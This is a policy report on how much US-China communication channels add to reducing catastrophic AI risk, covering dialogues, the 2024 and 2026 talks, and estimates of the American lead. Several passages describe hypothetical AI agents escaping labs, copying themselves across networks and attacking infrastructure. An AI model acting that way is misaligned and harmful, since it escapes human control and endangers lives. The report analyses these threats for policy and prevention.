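# How much do channels to Chinese policymakers add to reducing catastrophic AI risk?

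## What a channel is and what its marginal value means

Channels to Chinese policymakers are standing links, official or unofficial, through which people outside China exchange information about AI with people who make or advise on Chinese AI policy. Governments, think tanks and charitable funders spend money and staff time on them, partly in the hope of making an AI catastrophe less likely. People who share that hope disagree about how much one more channel would help, partly because they use the same words for different things.

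Suppose a dangerous AI model is copying itself across computer networks in both the United States and China. Water and power systems are failing, and nobody knows who released the model. An American official needs to quickly reach someone in Beijing who can say whether Chinese networks show the same pattern, and who understands the technology well enough to give a useful answer.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which 50 players acted as the president's senior security advisers in much the same scenario. They first learned that a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents, programs that pursue tasks on their own, had carried it out and were spreading worldwide. The players said that if China had done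 it, it was an act of war, and the United States should move to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. Seventeen of the players were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts, so the exercises are decent evidence of what Washington would want from Beijing. They provide no evidence that anyone in Beijing would respond, because all the players were on the American side.

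A channel's value also depends on who answers it. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the existing lines between the U.S. and Chinese governments lack people with the expertise to describe an AI failure and judge how serious it is.

### Channels and their neighbours

A channel is a standing link through which people in two countries can exchange information and get answers. A single letter or a chance meeting at a conference doesn't count, because neither is a standing link. Expertise on China, however deep, isn't a channel either, because it doesn't provide a way to get answers from people there. For example, an analyst in Washington who reads Chinese can learn that China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics. But if she wants to know whether this morning's outage in Guangdong is one of those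 incidents, she needs someone in China to reply. Expertise does make a channel more useful, since the caller must know whom to ask and how to interpret the answer.

Cooperation is joint action, such as both governments cutting off infected data centres in the same hour. A channel may or may not lead to it. The line that Karson and Koh propose would carry only voluntary communication, with no enforceable commitments, so it could work as designed and still produce no joint action.

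An agreement is a commitment, and it can exist without a channel. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement doesn't give officers on either side anyone to call. Countries can also plan a channel without an agreement. The two leaders' September summit ended with a plan for an incident line but no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Still, an agreement is weaker if nobody can discuss it afterwards. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a shared definition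 of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each country could use the same phrase to justify a different degree of machine autonomy. People from the two countries would have to write that definition together.

Channels come in several forms. An official dialogue, which diplomats call Track 1, is a series of talks between governments. An unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together experts who do not represent their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, for example, have convened one on AI and national security since 2019. Diplomats call an unofficial dialogue Track 1.5 if some officials attend. An incident channel is a line that governments keep ready to warn each other of a dangerous AI event and answer questions about it.

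The distinction between official and unofficial channels is less clear than the track numbers imply. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect Chinese participants in unofficial talks to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts. Those connections may limit what the Chinese participants can say, but they may also make them better at relaying messages, which is one reason people pursue Track 2 talks in China.

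An official dialogue also differs from an incident channel. The two governments named them separately when they agreed in September 2026 to have one of each, according to the wording reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with four jobs: working out shared definitions, routinely exchanging information, setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and reviewing incidents afterwards. Only the notification procedures amount to an incident channel. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response, so a gradual decline in a model's performance should not trigger the channel.

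### How China bears on catastrophic risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse, malfunction or war. This definition excludes many other reasonable worries, such as lost jobs and ordinary fraud. A channel might help with those too, but that would be a separate argument for it.

China affects this risk most obviously through the models that its companies and institutes build. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could fail or reach people who would misuse it, whether it was built in Hangzhou or San Francisco. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, so its maker cannot recall it once somebody finds that it helps with, for instance, building a biological weapon.

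The race between the two countries could also lead an American developer to cause a catastrophe, even if no Chinese model is dangerous. Developers who fear losing may cut corners on safety, and governments with the same fear may let them. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) notes that the Trump administration cited the need to outpace China as a reason for only the lightest regulation.

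The remaining route is through events that cross borders. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American nonprofit, describes AI agents that escape a lab with lax precautions and break into a rival country's critical infrastructure, or into military systems entangled with nuclear command. The country under attack might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate strike. She points out that American policy, as of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with severe consequences.

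A smaller case of this kind has already happened, without an escaped model or an attack. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, retells a CNN report that in spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The analyst's report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept the ship by force.

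### Marginal value

The total value of US-China links on AI is what the world would lose if all of them disappeared. Their marginal value is the difference that one more person, meeting or dollar would make, given what others would do anyway. Relations between Washington and Beijing on AI may matter enormously while one more meeting adds nothing, because the right people already know each other or because the people at the meeting can't influence anything. Most arguments that the relationship is important are about total value, so they aren't enough to justify a grant.

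The marginal value of a channel can be large even where the total value is large. *China-related AI safety and governance*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that because so few people do this work, one more should, other things equal, add a lot. The value of links also comes in jumps, since half a telephone line is worth nothing and finishing it adds the value of the whole line. What others do can raise or lower the value of the next unit. If two governments set up a line by themselves, a private group that was preparing one has less to add. But if the line exists and nobody has agreed on what counts as an incident, experts who can settle definitions may have become more useful than before. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* treats unofficial talks as valuable but no substitute for government ones. If that's right, official talks probably don't make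 unofficial ones redundant either.

The marginal value of a link to Beijing, V, can be written as a formula:

**V = p × (q₁ − q₀) × H − D**

The value of an extra link, V, is the chance that a link is needed (p), times the rise in the chance of a good outcome that the extra link brings over the links that would exist anyway (q₁ − q₀), times the harm averted (H), minus the expected harm that the link does (D). Without the extra link, the expected harm in situations where a link is needed is p × (1 − q₀) × H. With it, the expected harm from those situations is p × (1 − q₁) × H. V is the first amount minus the second, minus D.

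Here p is the chance that a situation arises in which an exchange with Beijing could change the outcome. Not every crisis involving China meets this test. The false report about the ship was a crisis, but a channel to Beijing was needed only if the Americans would have asked about the cargo and believed the reply, which is doubtful when the suspected cargo is nuclear. A channel can also be needed without a crisis, when two governments want to draft a rule together but have nobody to draft it with.

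The next two symbols, q₁ and q₀, are the chances of a good outcome with and without the extra link, and both assume that the need has arisen. A line that works well on quiet days adds little to q₁ if officials stop using it when relations sour, since sour relations and urgent need tend to come together. A government also can't warn Beijing about something it hasn't heard of, which limits q₁ further. Al-Sayed points out that American companies, not the US government, hold the facts about what their models do, and that some recent break-ins by AI models came to light only because the companies reported them. q₀ accounts for embassies, existing hotlines, scientists' private contacts, whatever new channels governments will build on their own, and the chance that China acts sensibly without any conversation.

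H is the harm averted, the gap between the bad outcome and the good one in the situation at hand. It covers only that situation, not the whole of catastrophic AI risk. For example, a link that stops two governments from fighting over a misread cyberattack averts that war but does nothing to prevent an engineered pandemic. If one link could serve in several situations, its value is the sum of p × (q₁ − q₀) × H over those situations, minus a single D. Where q₁ and q₀ are the same, the product is zero however large H is.

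The harm a channel can do, D, is easy to forget. Guest and colleagues warn that participants in a safety dialogue may pass on insights about how to build more powerful systems, come away more excited by the competition than worried by the danger, or lose credibility at home for meeting an adversary. They also think that careful organisers can reduce these risks. Karson and Koh add that China may ask for concessions in return for taking part in a channel, as it has with earlier ones. D is outside the multiplication because a leaked technique or a needless concession does harm even if no crisis comes, whereas a channel helps only if somebody needs it.

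V does not include the cost of the link. To compare a meeting in Singapore with, say, securing American laboratories, a funder has to divide the benefit of each by its cost.

### Where the arguments bite

Sceptics make three arguments against the value of channels. The first is that American labs lead, so the models most likely to cause a catastrophe will be American and talking to Beijing will seldom matter. This would lower p, and the argument's strength depends on the capability gap, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on a stated measure. The second is that Chinese decisions come from the top, so a link to scientists and middle-ranking officials never reaches the people who decide. This would lower q₁, unless the link runs through policy entrepreneurs, meaning advisers, scientists or former officials who promote an idea inside a government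 until the government adopts it. The third is that China copies Western rules, so Beijing would adopt reasonable safeguards without anyone having talked to it. This would raise q₀.

None of the three has to be entirely right to lower the estimated benefit, because the terms multiply. If a sceptic persuades a funder to halve both p and the difference between q₁ and q₀, the estimate falls to a quarter of its original value with D unchanged.

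The case for channels rests on three uses. The first is a verifiable limit, such as a cap on compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) with verification, which means checking that another party keeps an agreement without relying on its word. Supporters say that nobody can settle what to count or how to inspect it without links to Beijing, which implies that q₀ is close to zero. The second is a pause, a temporary halt, agreed or unilateral, to training or releasing more capable models. An American government that wants a pause will want to know whether China is halting too, which supports a higher p even if American labs lead. The third is a hotline, the everyday name for an incident channel. It supports a higher p because a runaway agent can cross a border no matter who built it, and a higher q₁ if one government can tell the other in time that an intrusion was an accident.

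Limits and pauses aim at prevention, and a hotline is for use if they fail. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, has published an argument that a sound defence needs both. The less someone trusts the limits and pauses, the higher they should set p for the hotline.

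## The channels that exist and what they have produced

American and Chinese specialists had been discussing AI in private for about five years when their governments first held formal talks on it, in May 2024. The official talks then lapsed until 2026, while the unofficial ones continued. The record of these talks is the best guide to q₀, the chance of a good outcome without an extra link.

### The unofficial dialogues

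The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has brought together two groups of national security and technology experts since 2019. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, convenes one group, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing convenes the other. They meet in neutral countries, and the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the meetings. The groups had met nine times by February 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which participants wrote shortly before the official talks began.

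Their subject is military AI. The teams agreed that weapons using AI should obey the laws of war, including the rules against targeting civilians and against harming them out of proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that such weapons need human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. At the ninth meeting, in Munich, they discussed the first six terms of a glossary they had begun, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, but didn't try to write shared ones. That is a small result for five years of meetings, though probably a useful one. A negotiator who knows that the other side's definition of "autonomous weapon" covers fewer machines than her own won't assume that both sides mean the same weapons when they use the term.

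The International Dialogues on AI Safety deal more directly with catastrophic risk. They bring together computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. The participants first met in England in October 2023 and have since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing, in March 2024, they signed a list of red lines for AI. For instance, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and none should help people build weapons of mass destruction. The signing showed that eminent Chinese scientists will publicly support such a list, but their signatures do not bind any company or ministry.

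Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has counted twelve unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West. Dialogues on AI differ a great deal in how much they have to do with catastrophe. For example, the National Committee on US-China Relations, or NCUSCR (2025), published the consensus of an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy. The two delegations agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no country can handle alone, and they also discussed tariffs, rare earths and market access. Another dialogue like this would add little to anyone's ability to deal with a runaway model. The count doesn't show how many of the twelve are of this kind, so a funder can't infer from it that the field is full.

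### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology on the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technologies, led the Americans, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The newsletter Geopolitechs reported soon after the meeting that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, although the ministry's arms control department negotiates on global AI governance. The Chinese delegation also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator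 and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Geopolitechs inferred from the delegation's makeup that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with Washington and only secondarily as a discussion of AI safety.

Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the American delegation brought technical experts for a detailed discussion of the most extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Americans could ask how China tests models for dangerous abilities, but most of the Chinese team was there to get the chip rules changed, which the Americans hadn't come to negotiate.

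Geopolitechs describes the same split among experts outside government, based on first-hand observation of several discussions of AI governance in the months before Geneva. The Americans kept asking whether China took existential risks seriously, by which they meant AI that could help someone make or control nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most of the Chinese participants wanted to know how far the export controls would go. Some of them thought China was already ahead on regulation, because Chinese companies had long had legal duties on watermarking, training data and safety evaluation, while American companies had only made voluntary promises. They may therefore have been unsure which standards Americans meant when asking whether China would match American ones.

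At the meeting, the Americans complained about China's "misuse of AI", probably meaning surveillance and disinformation, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two sides agreed only that AI brings opportunities and risks and needs global governance.

Whether that was a failure depends on what people expected. A US official had told the South China Morning Post beforehand that the talks would be an exchange of views on technical risks, without particular deliverables. Geopolitechs called the result "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but counted it a success because relations were so bad. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, was harsher two years later. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation with his colleague David Edelman, he called the meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared, with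 each side expecting a different agenda. Hass has an interest in saying this, because unofficial dialogues like the one he takes part in offer the preparation he found missing. But Singer, at a different think tank, describes the same mismatch, and Geopolitechs' list of attendees, which also supports his account, was compiled before anyone had a reason to explain away the result.

Both sides said in Geneva that they wanted to continue, and Geopolitechs expected a second round, but none took place. An account by Fudan University in Shanghai mentions nothing between the Geneva meeting and Donald Trump's return to the White House. No official on either side seems to have explained publicly why the remaining eight months of Biden's term passed without another meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the way political and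 technical people were matched, and want future delegations to pair senior officials with real experts. That would help, but the dispute over chips was much harder to resolve in eight months than a poor match of delegates. Singer notes that the United States had rejected any trade of "chips for safety" in 2024, so Beijing had little reason to expect more from a second meeting than from the first.

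Through another channel, somebody with good contacts in both capitals could have warned Washington that the Chinese delegation would arrive with a list of complaints about chips. The warning would have spared both delegations an awkward day in Geneva and might have led to a better agenda, but it wouldn't have made either government give way on chips.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This remains the clearest position on catastrophic AI risk that the two governments have expressed together.

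The statement covers only the final decision, so software can still sort radar signals, rank threats and show a president how many minutes remain. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the views of Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security centre, who thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He would rather see the two countries agree on red lines within those systems and bring in the other nuclear powers. Neither has happened. The United States had already committed to keeping a human in the loop in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so only China's agreement was new in Lima.

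The statement's effect on risk is hard to judge. It would have reduced risk a lot if China had been planning to let a machine launch its missiles, but nobody has produced evidence of such a plan. The public promise makes such a plan more embarrassing to adopt later. The statement also gave both bureaucracies a sentence on AI that their leaders had already approved, which is a better starting point than they had in Geneva, where there was no agreed text.

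After Lima came silence. The two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks between Geneva and 2026.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (CGTN, 2026). The announcement included no agenda, but Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal gangs, and could start within four to eight weeks.

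They started after about eighteen. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials were planning a meeting before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. It took place the weekend before the visit, during the eighth round of trade consultations between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue on AI" under that mechanism, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

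Between 2024 and 2026, the subject moved from diplomats and national security staff to tariff negotiators. Bessent and He are senior, they meet often, and each can get a quick answer from his president, which is a real improvement on Geneva. But people in a trade negotiation are certain to be thinking about export controls, and MacCarthy and Schonander advise keeping those controls out of talks on AI risk.

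Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then published their own accounts of what he and Trump had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council's text, which ChinaTechNews printed alongside the American one, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two sides agreed to use Trump's preferred term, according to the White House. If they did, the Chinese government stopped using it within a day.

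The name matters because it is ambiguous. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, and no such machine is known to exist, while the White House uses it for AI in general. A Chinese duty officer who receives a message about an "SI incident" should not have to work out which meaning the sender intended.

The dates differ as well. Washington wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while Beijing wrote "in November 2026", so an October meeting would have matched only the American wording. Washington also wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue, while Beijing wrote that they had agreed to establish it.

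The texts otherwise match. Both say that the two countries will use the dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and that they will set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Neither defines an incident, names an office to answer calls, or gives a date by which the channel should work. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. Below the list, it adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This may matter as much as the AI item, because the memorandum would raise q₀ for any AI incident that looks like a military attack, whatever happens to the AI channel.

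The two governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the United States was committed to talking but that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". When a reporter asked Guo on the Monday after the summit whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, he said that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the Americans, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two governments can still warn each other about a runaway model despite this disagreement, but a joint rule on testing would be harder to agree on because they would have to decide whether other countries get a say in it.

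### The round promised for November

In early October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, quoted people close to the Chinese negotiating team as saying that time had been very short in September and that the specifics would have to wait until the November meeting. Its article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed what those specifics might be. The two sides had to agree on which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They also had to decide which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and what should follow if one side failed to report. The account also wanted other countries to have a voice.

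On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. A month later Bessent said in a speech in New York that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

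The Shenzhen meeting produced the principle, announced by Bessent on his return, that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI. It is far broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, and much less clear. Warships of both navies carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor. Either the principle forbids these guns, which is hard to believe, or a human counts as "involved" by having switched the gun on, in which case the principle rules out very little. A week later, neither side had explained how the principle would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The headline of a report on the meeting in the Chinese magazine Caixin attributed an even broader statement to Xi, that the two countries should keep AI under human control at all times.

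By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the promised round of the dialogue had taken place or been cancelled. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or both governments may have decided to count the presidents' conversation as the round. But Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri dated 24 November, five days after the summit ended, still described the next round as scheduled for that month, though Abiri may have written that earlier. Most likely, the round was delayed. If so, the incident channel still had no public definition of an incident more than two months after the presidents agreed to set it up.

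### Did the unofficial talks lead to the official ones?

The case for funding another unofficial dialogue is much stronger if earlier ones brought about the Geneva talks, the Lima statement or the 2026 talks.

Participants make modest claims about these channels. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams wrote in 2024 that one aim of their discreet work was to "help lay a path" for the two governments to deal with each other directly. Edelman, speaking in 2026 after seven years of meetings, said that an unofficial dialogue can never claim better access than an official one and that he hoped it contributed better ideas. Governments can use or reject those ideas and keep "total deniability" either way.

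Deniability makes it hard to settle whether the dialogues had any influence. An official in Beijing who put a sentence from a Tsinghua paper into a briefing for Xi would probably not say so, and neither would his ministry. The lack of official acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence that the dialogues had none, but it also means outsiders can't verify the view of participants who believe they had some. The White House traced the Geneva talks to the Woodside summit. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), from Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese host of the Brookings dialogue, credits the 2026 restart to a consensus between the two presidents. But officials nearly always credit their leaders, so these accounts are weak evidence of who did the preparatory work.

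The Geneva meeting is better evidence, and it counts against the dialogues. Unofficial talks are supposed to prepare governments for each other, but after nine meetings between Brookings and Tsinghua, the two delegations still arrived with different agendas. A defender could fairly reply that the dialogue was about military AI and the Geneva meeting wasn't, and Geopolitechs' list of Chinese participants includes no one from the defence ministry. But that also means the dialogue had prepared the two countries for talks on military AI that they didn't hold.

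The Lima statement is the best case for the influence of unofficial talks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reported a common understanding on nuclear decisions before Geneva, at least six months before the presidents said much the same thing. But the American half of that understanding was already public policy in 2022, and the two governments could have agreed without help that a human should decide whether to start a nuclear war. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety China, instead credits the official meeting, writing that the Geneva talks "produced" the agreement. Singer thinks Geneva failed to deliver meaningful progress. None of these sources offers a draft, a memo or an official's recollection linking one event to the next. The unofficial talks may have helped Chinese officials feel that the sentence was safe to say, which would have been valuable, but this is a guess.

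Advances in AI models by the spring of 2026 are a strong rival explanation for why official talks restarted that year. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue ran through the Geneva meeting, the two-year gap and the restart, so it can't by itself explain why official talks stopped in one year and started again in another. Singer, writing on the eve of the Beijing summit, points out that Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. He then became the American lead for the AI talks, and keeping powerful models away from non-state actors became their stated purpose. In China, the think tank China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations cited Mythos as an example in an essay on managing AI risk on 13 May, the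 day Trump's visit began.

This explanation accounts for both the timing and the subject, which no explanation based on unofficial talks does, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Singer was arguing that the presidents should talk, not reporting why they had decided to. Some of the Chinese interest also predated Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for reviving the official dialogue, and at the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. The presidents' meeting schedule is another possible reason for the dialogue, since two presidents who expect to meet several times in a year need something to announce. Hass observes that announcing a dialogue in May committed them to showing some progress by September.

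Chinese commentators have another explanation, that Washington sought talks because it feared it was losing the AI race. According to Asia Times, they point to the partnerships China formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. But Trump had agreed to the dialogue two months earlier, so the partnerships can't have been the reason he agreed.

The two governments would probably have started talking in 2024 and again in 2026 without any unofficial dialogue. The dialogues may have had more effect on what officials said once they met. Two days before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's centre and Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the dialogue, called for ways to communicate about AI incidents. Four months later the governments agreed to create one. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had asked for incident reporting and early warning in the same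 week as Xiao, and by most accounts Bessent's team proposed the idea to the other side. Because several people proposed the same thing, we can't tell whose proposal mattered, or whether the outcome would have changed if one of them hadn't made it.

Better evidence may come soon. Yuyuan Tantian consulted core participants in the unofficial talks before describing the agenda for November, which suggests that people near the Chinese negotiators consider those participants worth asking. That agenda consists largely of definitions. If the two governments ever publish their definition of an AI incident, anyone will be able to compare its wording with the drafts that unofficial groups wrote first.

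## The argument that American labs lead

None of these talks would matter much if Chinese labs were too far behind to cause a catastrophe, or to spoil an American attempt to prevent one. The sceptics' argument that they are has four premises:

1. American labs are ahead.
2. They will stay ahead through the dangerous period, the years in which AI first becomes able to kill on a mass scale or escape human control.
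3. The danger comes from whoever is ahead.
4. The leader can slow down alone.

If all four are true, a government that fears an AI catastrophe can concentrate on a few American companies, and p, the chance that an exchange with Beijing could change the outcome, is small.

Many people hold parts of this argument, but few defend all of it in one place. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, says that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American labs with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety.

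The closest thing to the full argument is *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years, and that the safety rules under discussion would add only 1–2% to the cost of training a model. He is answering people who say that safety rules would lose America the race, not arguing against links with China, and he points out that most people who discuss a full pause want a mutual one. But if he is right, America can adopt those safety rules without asking Beijing for anything in return.

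### The lead in months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the American models on the market. He counted from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high on an index of general ability, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did at the start of September. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day and will drop again when a better Chinese model comes out, so the same method can give a lag of two months or four, depending on the date.

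Other measures of general ability give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, an American research group, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish. Mozilla favours open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

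For catastrophic risk, skill at hacking matters more than general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The two results don't show that the gap has started to widen again, because they come from different tests of different models. But two American models made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI warned that its figure couldn't predict whether open models would do the same.

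These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true American lead longer. Public tests also make the gap look smaller than it is, perhaps because developers tune their models to questions that anyone can read. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. On the other hand, the figures could overstate the lead, because Kimi and GLM are the best Chinese models that anyone can download, and a Chinese company could have a better one that it hasn't released. Still, no plausible correction would put China ahead. American labs lead, probably by three to ten months.

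### Whether the lead will last

The lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They modelled the cooling equipment on its buildings to work out how much power the computers inside could draw, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there. They estimate that the site has about as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Their estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, so the share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

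Comparing two sites is a better guide to the largest model each country could train in one place than to each country's total computing power. Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese sites may match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of less than two and a half to one. That ratio understates the American lead in computing power, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026 and that Huawei will probably stay about four years behind until 2030. Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled, so they have more compute than Huawei's output alone would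 provide.

By Alexander's conversion, a tenfold advantage in compute should give a lead of one to two years. The measured lead is much shorter, and it was also short two years ago. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released it. The conversion may be wrong, or American labs may be holding back their best work. But the main reason is probably the one Alexander gives, that most advances in one country soon spread to the other or are stolen.

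If so, Chinese labs can stay close behind American labs without matching them. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says open models are perpetually catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects closed labs to pull away in at least one area because they may be able to train their models directly on user feedback.

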